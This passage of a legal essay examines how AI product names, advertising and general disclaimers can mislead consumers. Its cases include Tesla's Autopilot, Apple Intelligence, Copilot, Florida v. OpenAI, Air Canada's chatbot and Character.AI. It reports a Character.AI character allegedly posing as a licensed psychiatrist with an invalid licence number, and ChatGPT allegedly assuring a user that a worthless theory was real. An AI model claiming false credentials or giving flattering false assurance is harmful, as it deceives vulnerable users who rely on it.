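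Tesla complied by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the department announced that there would be no suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Four days earlier, Tesla had sued, asking a Los Angeles court to vacate the order (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). According to Particle News, Tesla argues that regulators never proved that consumers were confused and that buyers saw repeated disclosures before they paid.

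Neither argument looks strong if the court applies ordinary deception law, which doesn't require proof that anyone was actually confused. The judge also had survey evidence on how people understood Tesla's marketing.

### "Autopilot" in a German court

A private German watchdog, the Zentrale zur Bekämpfung unlauteren Wettbewerbs, had brought a similar case six years earlier. Businesses fund it to police unfair competition, and it can sue in its own name. It objected to Tesla's order page for the Model 3, where Tesla offered "Autopilot" as standard and "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" ("full potential for autonomous driving") as an option, and stated that automatic driving in towns would arrive by the end of the year.

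Tesla stated at the foot of the page that all currently active functions required the driver's active supervision. The watchdog complained that customers had to scroll down to find this notice, that no asterisk led them to it, and that those who found it would not understand it. Tesla replied that many customers could see the notice without scrolling and that the rest would know to scroll.

Tesla also told the court that its customers were well informed about technology, read carefully before spending so much money, and understood "Autopilot" as a general word for driver assistance. In a survey it had commissioned, 98% of respondents did not associate the word with a car that could drive fully autonomously. In the same defence, Tesla maintained that its cars could already, in principle, drive entirely by themselves. A company can make both arguments, but the second makes it harder to believe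 that Tesla did not intend anyone to think its cars could drive themselves.

The Munich regional court ruled for the watchdog in July 2020 and banned the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach. Its judgment, *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (LG München I, 2020), starts from the rule that German judges assess an advertisement as a whole, by its overall impression. But the court held that judges may consider a statement separately if it has a meaning of its own, and that "Autopilot" does because it suggests a car that can drive fully autonomously.

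Tesla appealed, and the higher regional court in Munich reversed the ruling except on future features, where Tesla has to be more careful about what it announces. The decision is final, according to electrive's *Autopilot doesn't keep quite what it promises in Germany* (2022). Basic Thinking (2022) also reports that Tesla largely prevailed.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is probably that the EU's hypothetical average consumer can be expected to read to the bottom of the page before ordering a car for tens of thousands of euros.

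The two cases also concerned different beliefs. The German watchdog said customers would think the car was fully autonomous, meaning Level 5. The California judge asked whether people would think they could stop paying constant attention, which far more people could believe. Tesla's 98% survey dealt only with full autonomy, so a respondent who thought Autopilot let drivers answer a text message on the motorway would have counted in Tesla's favour. That mistake is the dangerous one, because a driver who knows the car isn't fully autonomous can still look away for ten seconds.

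The wording also differed. "Full potential for autonomous driving" is vaguer than "Full Self-Driving Capability", and the California case included the sentence about trips with no action required. The courts come closest to agreeing on claims about future features. The Munich appeal judges left Tesla liable for announcing features it did not yet have, and the California judge refused to treat Tesla's present-tense description as a statement of its plans.

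Despite winning in Germany, Tesla later changed its system's name in Europe. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing, and told the public that a vehicle with FSD Supervised "is not self-driving". By October, Tesla's European websites called the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", while its American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a way to help win approval in more countries. Regulators who decide whether a product may go on sale can evidently get its name changed without proving that the name misleads anyone.

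### Apple Intelligence and "Available Now"

The dispute over Apple Intelligence was about when its features became available. Apple used the name for a set of AI features on phones, tablets and computers, and promoted them to sell the iPhone 16 in September 2024. Its website showed the words "Available Now" above descriptions of the features. Several were not available when the phone went on sale, including custom emoji, image tools and the link to ChatGPT. Apple released them in stages between October 2024 and March 2025.

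The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, opened an inquiry as part of its routine monitoring. In April 2025 it concluded that "Available Now" reasonably conveyed that everything listed beneath it had been available when the iPhone 16 launched. Apple had disclosed the real timetable in footnotes and small print, but the NAD found that those disclosures were not clear and conspicuous enough or close enough to the claim.

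The NAD objected to Apple putting a short, confident headline over a list of features and the dates somewhere else. That objection did not depend on any error in the footnotes. Apple could easily have fixed the problem by printing a date beside each feature, which would have marked the exceptions to "Available Now." Tesla's case is harder because the company could not clarify "Full Self-Driving" without contradicting the name.

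Apple had promoted a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, under the same headline. It would understand what was on the screen, draw on the user's messages and calendar, and carry out tasks across several apps. In March 2025 Apple announced that these features would take longer than planned. It updated its promotional material during the inquiry and told the NAD that it had permanently withdrawn a video called "More Personal Siri". The NAD recommended that Apple modify or discontinue its availability claims. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since been released, but said it would follow the recommendations.

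In *Landsheft v. Apple*, filed in a California federal court in March 2025, buyers sought money from Apple, alleging that its advertising had led people to buy new iPhones for a version of Siri that did not exist. Other buyers brought similar suits. In May 2026 Apple agreed to settle for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no judge or jury decided what the advertisements conveyed. The settlement still shows the financial risk. Apple could have moved its footnote at no cost, but the footnote became part of the dispute once the advertised features failed to arrive.

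### Copilot: one name for several products

"Copilot" is a more modest name than "Autopilot" because it implies that a human is in charge. The NAD objected that Microsoft used the name for too many things.

Microsoft 365 Copilot includes assistants inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and other programs, as well as Business Chat, a chat window that can draw on a customer's files, emails and meetings. Microsoft advertised Business Chat as working seamlessly across all of a user's data. In its June 2025 decision, which also grew out of routine monitoring, the NAD found that Business Chat could not do everything the assistants inside the programs could, and that users had to carry out some steps by hand to get the same results. The NAD concluded that, because Microsoft called all of them Copilot, consumers would not necessarily understand the difference. It recommended that Microsoft clearly and conspicuously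 disclose the material limits on how Business Chat helps users.

A customer who has watched Copilot build a slide deck in PowerPoint may expect it to do the same in the chat window, because both products are called Copilot. This can happen even if every sentence in the advertising is true.

The NAD also reviewed Microsoft's claim that over 6 weeks, 10 weeks and more than 10 weeks, 67%, 70% and 75% of Copilot users "say they are more productive". Microsoft had a study in which users did say this, but the NAD thought readers would take the figures as evidence that Copilot really raises productivity. The study showed that users perceived a gain, which was not a good fit for an objective claim. The NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

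People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools may well save time where those did not, but Microsoft's figures still rely on users' own impressions, which can be wrong in the same way. The rise from 67% to 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing who answered at each stage. If people who disliked Copilot had stopped using it by week ten, the percentage would climb even if nobody's opinion had changed.

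Microsoft disagreed with the NAD about what its wording implied, but said that it would follow the recommendations.

### A name goes where its qualifier doesn't

A company prints a disclaimer in a particular place, such as the foot of an order page, but the product's name appears in many more places, including the price list, the settings menu and the monthly bill. Customers use the name when they recommend the product to friends, and journalists use it with no duty to repeat the disclaimer.

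David Waller's lawsuit against Tesla shows how this can work. His lawyers' filing, Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), contains allegations, not findings. It says that Waller, who lives in Kentucky, bought a Model S in June 2020 and paid $7,000 extra for Full Self-Driving Capability. It lists fourteen news articles that he relied on in addition to the order page, two of which have "Full Self-Driving" in the headline. The complaint also alleges that Tesla doesn't use conventional advertising and counts on the public profile of its chief executive, Elon Musk, to generate coverage. If that is right, most of what Waller read about the product came from people who used Tesla's name for it but didn't have to include Tesla's caveats.

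Judge Rita Lin made a related inference in 2025, when she let California buyers sue Tesla as a group over its claim that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. *Class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025) quotes her reasoning. She found that buyers spending thousands of dollars had almost certainly read Tesla's description of its products, because the company was the main source of information about them. She also reasoned that YouTube videos, news articles and word of mouth would reinforce "Tesla's core message" even where they left out the hardware claim.

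In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit undid the class action because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the hardware claim, which left too many individual questions about who had seen it (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

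Everyone who buys a package called Full Self-Driving sees its name, whereas a sentence on a website reaches only the people who visit that page. A suit based on the name alone might therefore avoid the problem that defeated this one, but the buyers would have to prove that the name by itself misled them, without relying on the much more explicit hardware claim.

The same thing would happen with the symptom app if the company called it "Pocket Doctor". The grey warning would stay under the text box, while the name would appear on the phone's home screen, at the top of every notification and whenever a friend recommended the app.

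A regulator who objects to a name can order the company to drop it or to add a qualifier. American law tends to favour the qualifier. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the FTC had ordered a coat maker to stop using the name "Alpacuna" because some buyers would think the coats contained vicuña, an expensive wool. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the agency had not properly considered whether adding a few words would be enough to prevent the confusion. Trade names can be valuable, and the Court did not want the FTC to destroy one unnecessarily.

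California's acceptance of "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" fits that approach. The qualifier is at least part of the name, so it appears wherever Tesla prints the name in full. But it contradicts "Full" and sits beside the words that the judge had called unambiguously false. Owners, reporters and Musk also mostly call the product FSD, which drops the qualifier. "Tesla Assisted Driving" avoids this weakness because the limit is part of the ordinary meaning of the words.

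### Do buyers learn what a name means?

Companies can reply that names acquire meanings through use, as "hot dog" has. Drivers who have used Autopilot and seen its reminders to keep their hands on the wheel know that they have to supervise it, whatever the name might suggest to someone who has never used it. On this view, a regulator who analyses a name without considering how customers understand it will find confusion that customers overcame years ago.

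The cases give the argument some support. In Tesla's German survey, almost nobody associated "Autopilot" with full autonomy, and Tesla kept the name there. After the California ruling, Tesla said that no customer had come forward with a problem (O'Kane, 2025, in *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*). The word's older aviation meaning also helps Tesla, since pilots stay in the cockpit when they use an autopilot.

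The lack of customer complaints is weak evidence, though, because people who hold a false belief don't know they have anything to complain about. Waller's complaint also shows that some customers did complain, though not to the DMV. The survey was Tesla's own and addressed the version of the question most favourable to the company.

The bigger difficulty is that owners find out what Full Self-Driving (FSD) does after paying for it, while the law protects people who are deciding whether to pay. Tesla also kept updating the software behind the FSD name, and Microsoft used the Copilot name for tools with different abilities, so what a customer learned from one version could be wrong about the next. Some limits also take a long time to discover. A driver soon learns that a car can't park itself in a tight space, but a driver whose car has handled a thousand motorway exits correctly has mostly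 learned to trust it, and may stop watching before the exit it gets wrong.

The strength of the argument also depends on the kind of name. "Autopilot" and "Copilot" are metaphors, and a metaphor can come to mean the product itself, as "hot dog" has. "Full Self-Driving" is a description, and buyers have no reason to look for a special meaning when the ordinary one makes sense. The California judge drew nearly the same distinction, calling "Autopilot" ambiguous and "Full Self-Driving" false. When a metaphor has stood for the same product for years, its learned meaning is a serious defence, which a survey of new buyers could test. The defence is weaker for a name that describes an ability the product lacks, because it relies on customers learning that the name is untrue.

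## Chatbots that carry a general warning

A regulator has far fewer specific claims to challenge with a general-purpose chatbot than with a product sold as "Full Self-Driving" or "98% accurate". The name ChatGPT implies nothing about accuracy. OpenAI promotes the product for so many tasks that no single percentage could describe how well it does them, and it warns users under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If the company misleads people about reliability, it does so through the presentation as a whole. Florida sued over that presentation in June 2026.

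### The advertisements in Florida v. OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman of deceiving and endangering Floridians. Most of its 83 pages are about violence, suicide and harm to children, but it also alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as far more reliable than it is.

The state describes advertisements showing ordinary people using ChatGPT for serious work. In the "Generations of Farming" campaign, a family uses it to help run a 2,000-acre farm, where it records harvests, draws planting maps, diagnoses crop problems and keeps the business records. In another campaign, a family tamale business uses it for computer code, prices, mechanical faults, staff issues and advice on public speaking. Other advertisements cover recipes, car repairs and self-care plans, and some of OpenAI's social media posts promote ChatGPT for managing health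 care.

The complaint also cites a 2025 blog post in which OpenAI wrote that its ChatGPT agent beat humans at realistic data-science tasks "by a significant margin", and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". According to the state, the advertisements never disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong or invent information. The complaint calls ChatGPT "shockingly unreliable" and "incapable of performing in the way consumers are made to expect".

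Four of the ten counts come under Florida's deception statute, for unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices and the collection of children's data. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The accuracy allegations matter most to the deceptive-practices count. The fraud count covers only OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.

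Florida's test for deception is close to the FTC's, and the statute requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. A court can therefore consider the net impression of the farm advertisement. It can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

The state still has to show which false belief the advertisements create. Few viewers would conclude that ChatGPT never errs, but many might conclude that it is dependable enough to help run a farm. To prove that false, the state would need evidence about farm work. The complaint's evidence is mostly about other things: bad tax advice, lawyers whom courts fined for filing invented cases, and a study by public broadcasters of chatbots' answers about the news. Some of the evidence is also old. A judge fined the New York lawyer in 2023, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since.

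The advertising and the evidence about reliability match most closely on health. The state cites posts that promote ChatGPT for health care and a study in which people who used chatbots to work out what was wrong with them did no better than people who didn't.

OpenAI could call "Ph.D. level experts" puffery, but the phrase names a kind of person, as DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" did. OpenAI may have meant that the model can answer questions as hard as those a doctoral researcher answers, and it has benchmark scores to support that. Consumers may also expect an expert to rarely make things up and to admit not knowing. A model can do well on hard questions and still lack both qualities.

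OpenAI has described ChatGPT more modestly in court. The insurer Nippon Life sued it in Chicago, claiming that ChatGPT had helped a woman breach a settlement and flood the court with filings. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. The two positions are compatible, because the law regulates legal practice rather than legal knowledge. But a consumer who hears "expert in your pocket" is unlikely to see that distinction without help.

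### The warning the complaint leaves out

The complaint never mentions the warning under the chat box. It alleges that OpenAI's take-it-or-leave-it terms give consumers no reasonable chance to understand how the product works, and that OpenAI failed to warn adequately about known hazards. But the missing warnings the state lists concern self-harm, violence, cognitive decline and addiction, not wrong answers.

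This may be deliberate. The allegation about undisclosed errors covers only the advertisements, which people see before they open the app. The FTC takes the view that a later warning doesn't excuse a misleading first contact, such as an advertisement, and its commissioners applied that view to TurboTax. Australia's High Court took a similar view of TPG's broadband offer.

OpenAI has a better reply than TPG did. TPG's customers were about to sign a contract for at least six months. ChatGPT is free to try, so someone who opens it because of an advertisement and then reads the warning has lost very little. The harm comes when a person relies on a wrong answer, and the warning is on the screen at that moment. Florida would have to respond that people arrive already believing the advertisement, and that one short line doesn't change their minds. Experiments could test this, but the complaint cites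 none.

The terms of use would be a weaker defence because, as the complaint points out, people can start using ChatGPT without an account, before OpenAI has shown them any terms.

So far OpenAI's public replies have been about safety. *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement listing its protections for minors, including parental controls and a tool that predicts users' ages. The complaint also refers to two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support, according to KAFE's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

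The parties first disputed which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that the state's references to a federal children's privacy law raised federal questions. Florida replied that it was relying only on state law (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). In September the federal judge agreed that the court had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

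On 28 September the state asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026. Neither demand concerns accuracy, so the case could end in a judgment or settlement that does not address the farm advertisement.

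### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader with many warnings

OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia trial court considered whether a false statement by ChatGPT could be defamatory.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. When he pasted in passages of the document, the summaries were accurate. When he pasted in a link to it, ChatGPT first responded that it could not open links. He tried again, and it produced a summary in which the group's founder accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the summary was false and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

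While the case was briefly in federal court, OpenAI argued that Riehl had not believed the statements and that it would have been unreasonable to believe them (MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Radio Host's Libel Lawsuit*). The case returned to state court, where Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. She gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no damage. The warnings supported the first reason and also helped OpenAI show that it had taken care.

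Riehl had much more than a general warning, though. OpenAI's terms and its on-screen notice warned of false output, but he had also just seen ChatGPT reply that it couldn't open the link, he had access to the real document, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. Someone who had seen only the line under the chat box would have had far less reason to doubt the summary.

The ruling is also a poor guide to deception cases because it concerned how one well-warned reader would understand one statement about one man, not what an advertisement conveys to a general audience. It is a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

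OpenAI would also have to be careful not to push the argument too far. If it told a Florida jury that no reasonable person takes ChatGPT's answers as fact, the state could play the advertisement in which a family relies on those answers to run a farm.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: the right answer one click away

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, a chatbot's wrong answer included a link to the correct information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused the refund.

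Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The airline also argued that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the correct policy by following the chatbot's link. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

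This reasoning is a problem for any company that tells users to check its chatbot's answers. The link was inside the answer, closer than almost any chatbot's warning is to the sentence it is meant to qualify. It didn't help, because nothing about it suggested that the answer was wrong.

The decision has limited reach. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about Air Canada's own rules, which customers can reasonably expect an airline to get right, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash is not asking about OpenAI's own policies. Moffatt's conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, when most people had not heard that chatbots invent things. Rivers also did not have to weigh a notice that the chatbot could err. The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, not deceptive advertising, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts.

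### Pennsylvania v. Character.AI: an answer that contradicts the label

Character.AI lets people create and chat with AI characters, and has more than 20 million monthly users. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the service's owner, Character Technologies, over characters that present themselves as doctors.

Fortune (2026) reports that a state investigator opened an account and searched for "psychiatry", which brought up many characters. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) describes the alleged conversation with one of them, called Emilie. After the investigator described his low mood, Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment, saying this was within her remit "as a Doctor". The chatbot also claimed to have trained in medicine and to hold psychiatric licences in Britain and Pennsylvania, and gave a Pennsylvania licence number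 that the state alleges was invalid.

The company's defence is that its characters are fictional and labelled as such. If users believed that label, it would protect them better than "can make mistakes" does, because nobody should take medical advice from a made-up person. But Emilie's replies contradicted the label by including a licence number, which people use to check that a doctor is real.

Whether a reasonable user believes the general warning or the character's claim to be licensed depends on why they are using the chatbot. Someone writing a hospital drama with Emilie would treat the licence number as part of the story. Someone who feels depressed and searches for "psychiatry" might think it is real, especially since the character's answer came later and was more specific than the warning. The company could also reply that role-play is pointless if characters keep stepping out of their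 roles. That is fair for most characters, but a company could let a character play a psychiatrist and still block it from giving a real state's licence details.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Pennsylvania's suit rests on the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine without a licence. Rather than framing the case as deception, the state argues that the chatbot held itself out as a licensed doctor. On that theory the warning label may count for little even if the chatbot fooled nobody, because licensing laws regulate who may use the title. The state has asked for a preliminary injunction (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*). The facts it describes are allegations.

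A chatbot's answers can undercut a warning about accuracy in the same way. The Florida complaint describes how Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks developing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. He repeatedly asked whether the theory was real, and one reply assured him that he was "deep in the woods of something real". The theory turned out to be worthless. A general warning is meant to make people ask that question, but when Brooks asked it, ChatGPT gave him another wrong answer.

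### Italy and the wording of DeepSeek's warning

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the general warning given by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot had become popular worldwide that January. AGCM alleged that the company had not warned users clearly, immediately and intelligibly enough that its models could hallucinate. Under the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, leaving out information that the average consumer needs can be as misleading as a false statement.

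The authority accepted DeepSeek's commitments and closed the case in a decision published in January 2026, without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. DeepSeek's warning had been a short line in English describing the output as AI-generated and for reference only. The company agreed to give the warning in Italian and to make it easier to see and understand. It also described its technical work on reducing hallucinations, and the authority accepted that developers cannot yet eliminate them. If DeepSeek breaks the commitments, the authority can fine it up to €10 million.

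The DeepSeek case supports the argument that the risk of hallucination is material, because a regulator treated silence or vagueness about that risk as a possible violation even without a boastful advertisement to correct. The remedy is modest. DeepSeek improved the prominence and presentation of its warning, two of the FTC's four Ps, so Italian users can more easily learn that the chatbot can be wrong, but they still won't know which answers are wrong.

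### What a user can learn from a general warning

The Florida complaint quotes a study in which two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, to a chatbot. The chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. Both would have seen the same general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

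Probability gives a precise version of the problem. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that a warning appears beside it, is

P(wrong | warning) = P(warning | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(warning).

A general warning appears beside every answer, so P(warning | wrong) and P(warning) both equal 1. By Bayes' rule, P(wrong | warning) then equals P(wrong), the chance of a wrong answer without the warning. The warning can teach users that the product makes errors, if they didn't know, but it can't help them tell a good answer from a bad one.

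A warning that appears only on some answers can help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the company adds a note to 80% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, to 10% of the right ones. About 30% of the answers with a note would be wrong, compared with about 1% of those without one.

| What the user sees | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share that are wrong |
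|---|---|---|---|
| General warning on every answer | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Specific note on this answer | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| No specific note on this answer | 10 | 855 | 1% |

With the specific note, a user knows to check 135 answers instead of 1,000, and catches 40 of the 50 errors by doing so.

Companies have good reasons to prefer a general warning. A chatbot that answers questions about everything can't list everything it gets wrong, and a company that knew which answers were wrong would correct them instead of labelling them. Notes on specific answers can also mislead people about the answers without notes. If the company's notes caught only 30% of the wrong answers in the example, nearly 4% of the unmarked answers would still be wrong. Users might treat unmarked answers as safe even though they were hardly safer than before.

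The first two objections are weaker than they look, because a company only needs to know which kinds of question produce more errors, not which answers are wrong, and it can find that out by testing. The objection about poor notes is stronger, so a company should measure how well its notes work before relying on them, and perhaps keep the general warning as well.

The best argument for a general warning is that it usually comes with an instruction to check important answers. A user who always did so would be safe without knowing which answers were likely to be wrong. How many users do this is an empirical question. But some answers are much harder to check than others. Anyone can look up the date of a battle, while a user who wants to check a diagnosis needs a doctor, and may have opened the chatbot because no doctor was available. The advice to check becomes less useful the more advertisements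 promote ChatGPT for tasks like diagnosis.

### "Can err" and "errs often on questions like yours"

The symptom app's warning could mean that the app errs now and then, as everyone does, or that it errs often on a particular kind of question. The second meaning is the accurate one, and the company knows it, because it knows its app does badly on rare illnesses.

Suppose the app identifies common illnesses correctly 97% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time, and that 500 of its 10,000 users have a rare illness. It will be wrong for 285 of the 9,500 users with common illnesses and for 350 of the 500 with rare ones. That is 635 wrong answers, or about 6%, and more than half of them go to the 5% of users with rare illnesses.

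A user who reads the warning as "can err" might guess that one answer in twenty is wrong. That is close to the average and slightly too high for someone with a common illness, but dangerously low for someone with a rare illness, for whom seven answers in ten are wrong. Read this way, the warning also doesn't contradict the film's message, since doctors err now and then too.

The second reading would correct the film, but nothing in "can make mistakes" suggests it. A company that relied on the line would have to argue that reasonable consumers take a statement about every answer to mean that one group of answers is especially bad, which they seem unlikely to do.

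The warning "This app often misses rare illnesses" leaves users to guess whether they are affected, because people with a rare illness usually don't know they have one. Intuit similarly left taxpayers to guess whether their returns were "simple". The company could describe the risk through something users do know, such as whether a doctor has failed to explain their symptoms. If 40% of the people in that group have a rare illness, and the app is wrong for 70% of them and 3% of the rest, it will be wrong for about 30% of the group (0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 70%). The warning could then be: "If a doctor has already been unable to explain your symptoms, about three in ten of our answers are wrong."

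A general warning would be much easier to defend for an app that was wrong 6% of the time on every kind of illness. The company would have no pattern to disclose, and "can make mistakes" would leave out only the error rate. Whether a general warning is enough therefore depends partly on how unevenly the errors are distributed and on what the company knows about that.

If Florida's case reaches the exchange of evidence, the state could ask OpenAI for its internal error rates by subject and compare them with the subjects in its advertisements. A high error rate on health questions, combined with a post encouraging people to manage their health care with ChatGPT, would give the state a stronger case than the missing line in the farm advertisement does.

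## What users take away, and how it is measured

To prove deception, Florida would have to show both that ChatGPT often gets health questions wrong and what Floridians believed after seeing the advertisements. Commissioners and judges can identify a reasonably clear claim from the advertisement alone, but for subtler claims the strongest evidence is usually a copy test, which surveys people about what the advertisement conveyed to them.

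### How a copy test works

A researcher first recruits people who might use the product. For the symptom app, that means adults who look up health problems on their phones, and probably not doctors or people who work in advertising. A court may give a survey little weight if the researcher asked the wrong people.

The researcher then randomly assigns each person to a test group, which sees the real advertisement, or a control group, which sees the same advertisement without the supposedly misleading part. Deciding what to remove is often the hardest step. A control version of the app's film could keep the woman, the phone and the illness, but cut the scene in which her doctor gives the same diagnosis.

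Next, the researcher asks open questions, such as "What did the film tell you about the app?", and coders who don't know which version each person saw sort the answers. These answers are persuasive because nobody suggested them, but people tend to mention only the main point. The researcher then asks closed questions, such as "Does the film suggest that the app is reliable for diagnosis, suggest that it is not, or suggest neither?" These reveal beliefs that people wouldn't have volunteered, but they also lead some people to agree with whatever the researcher suggests.

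Finally, the researcher subtracts the control group's result from the test group's. Some people will call any app reliable because they like technology, are guessing or tend to say yes. Both groups contain roughly equal numbers of these people, so the difference is the effect of the doctor scene.

### A survey for the symptom app

Suppose the FTC surveys 400 people about the film, 200 in each group (all numbers here are invented). In the test group, 42% say the film suggests that the app is reliable for diagnosis, compared with 15% in the control group, for a net result of 27 percentage points. With groups of that size, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true effect probably lies between 19 and 35. With 50 people in each group, the likely range would be 10 to 44.

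The FTC could test disclaimers by adding more groups. If a third group saw the film with the app's grey warning line on the screen and 39% still called the app reliable for diagnosis, the line would have removed 3 of the 27 points. If a fourth group heard the narrator say that the app misses most rare illnesses, and the share fell to 20%, that sentence would have removed 22 points.

The company could reasonably object to the 42% figure, though. If its app gets common illnesses right 97% of the time, people who call it reliable for diagnosis are mostly correct. The false belief is that the app is also reliable for rare illnesses, so the survey needs a question about those. Tesla's German survey had a similar flaw because it covered only full autonomy.

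### How large the net share has to be

The FTC has never set a percentage for what counts as a "significant minority". In the biodegradable plastics case, subtracting the control result from Frederick's figures leaves 20 percentage points for plastic bags and 31 to 36 for bottles. The Sixth Circuit also accepted the rival survey's 23%, which had no control result to subtract. It had earlier let FTC findings stand at 10% or 15%.

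Courts use similar figures when competitors sue each other under the Lanham Act. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a dispute over the antacid Mylanta Night Time Strength, the Third Circuit accepted a survey in which 15% of respondents were misled about what the product did.

Under these precedents, a net 27 points would comfortably support the FTC's case, and even 19 would probably be enough. TurboTax's results were closer to the threshold. Subtracting the 33% who agreed after seeing only the brand name leaves net effects of 12 to 24 points for the four advertisements Intuit tested.

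### "Results not typical"

The FTC has known for two decades that short warnings do little to correct a vivid success story. Two marketing professors, Hastak and Mazis, ran the main experiments for the agency. In *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (2003), they used a dietary supplement booklet made up of three pages of testimonials, mostly from elderly people, about various diseases. They tested whether readers concluded that the product worked and that the results were typical, and whether disclosures changed either conclusion. A second study, *Effects of Consumer Testimonials* (2004), extended the work to print advertisements for weight loss products, supplements and business opportunities.

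The Tan Sheet's *Disclosure Statements In Testimonial Ads Largely Ineffective* reported to the supplement trade that disclosures in testimonial ads mostly failed. Researchers tested "Results not typical" and a blunter notice saying that the testimonials came from a few people and that readers were not likely to have similar results. Even with the blunter notice, too many readers thought the testimonials were representative.

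The FTC rewrote its endorsement guides in 2009 because of these findings. Advertisers who show an unusually good result must now disclose what consumers can generally expect, unless they can prove the result is typical. The agency did not rule out that a strong disclaimer could work in a particular advertisement, and it invited advertisers to show this by testing. After a settlement with the diet company Medifast, the FTC's *Life in the (Medi)fast lane* (2012) told other marketers that "results will vary" disclaimers "aren't likely to disclaim anything".

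The symptom app's film is a testimonial showing one real woman who received one correct diagnosis. The warning that the app "can make mistakes" serves the same purpose as "results not typical" in diet pill advertisements. It may be less effective, because "results not typical" at least refers to the result shown in the advertisement. The old studies of supplement advertising are a reason to test the app's warning, but they can't replace that test because chatbots are a different product.

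### Confident wording and longer explanations

A chatbot's own answers also influence how reliable people think it is. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by showing people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asking how confident they were that each was correct. The difference between those ratings and the model's internal confidence is the *calibration gap*. If a model is internally 60% confident in its answers and readers are 85% confident in them, the gap is 25 points.

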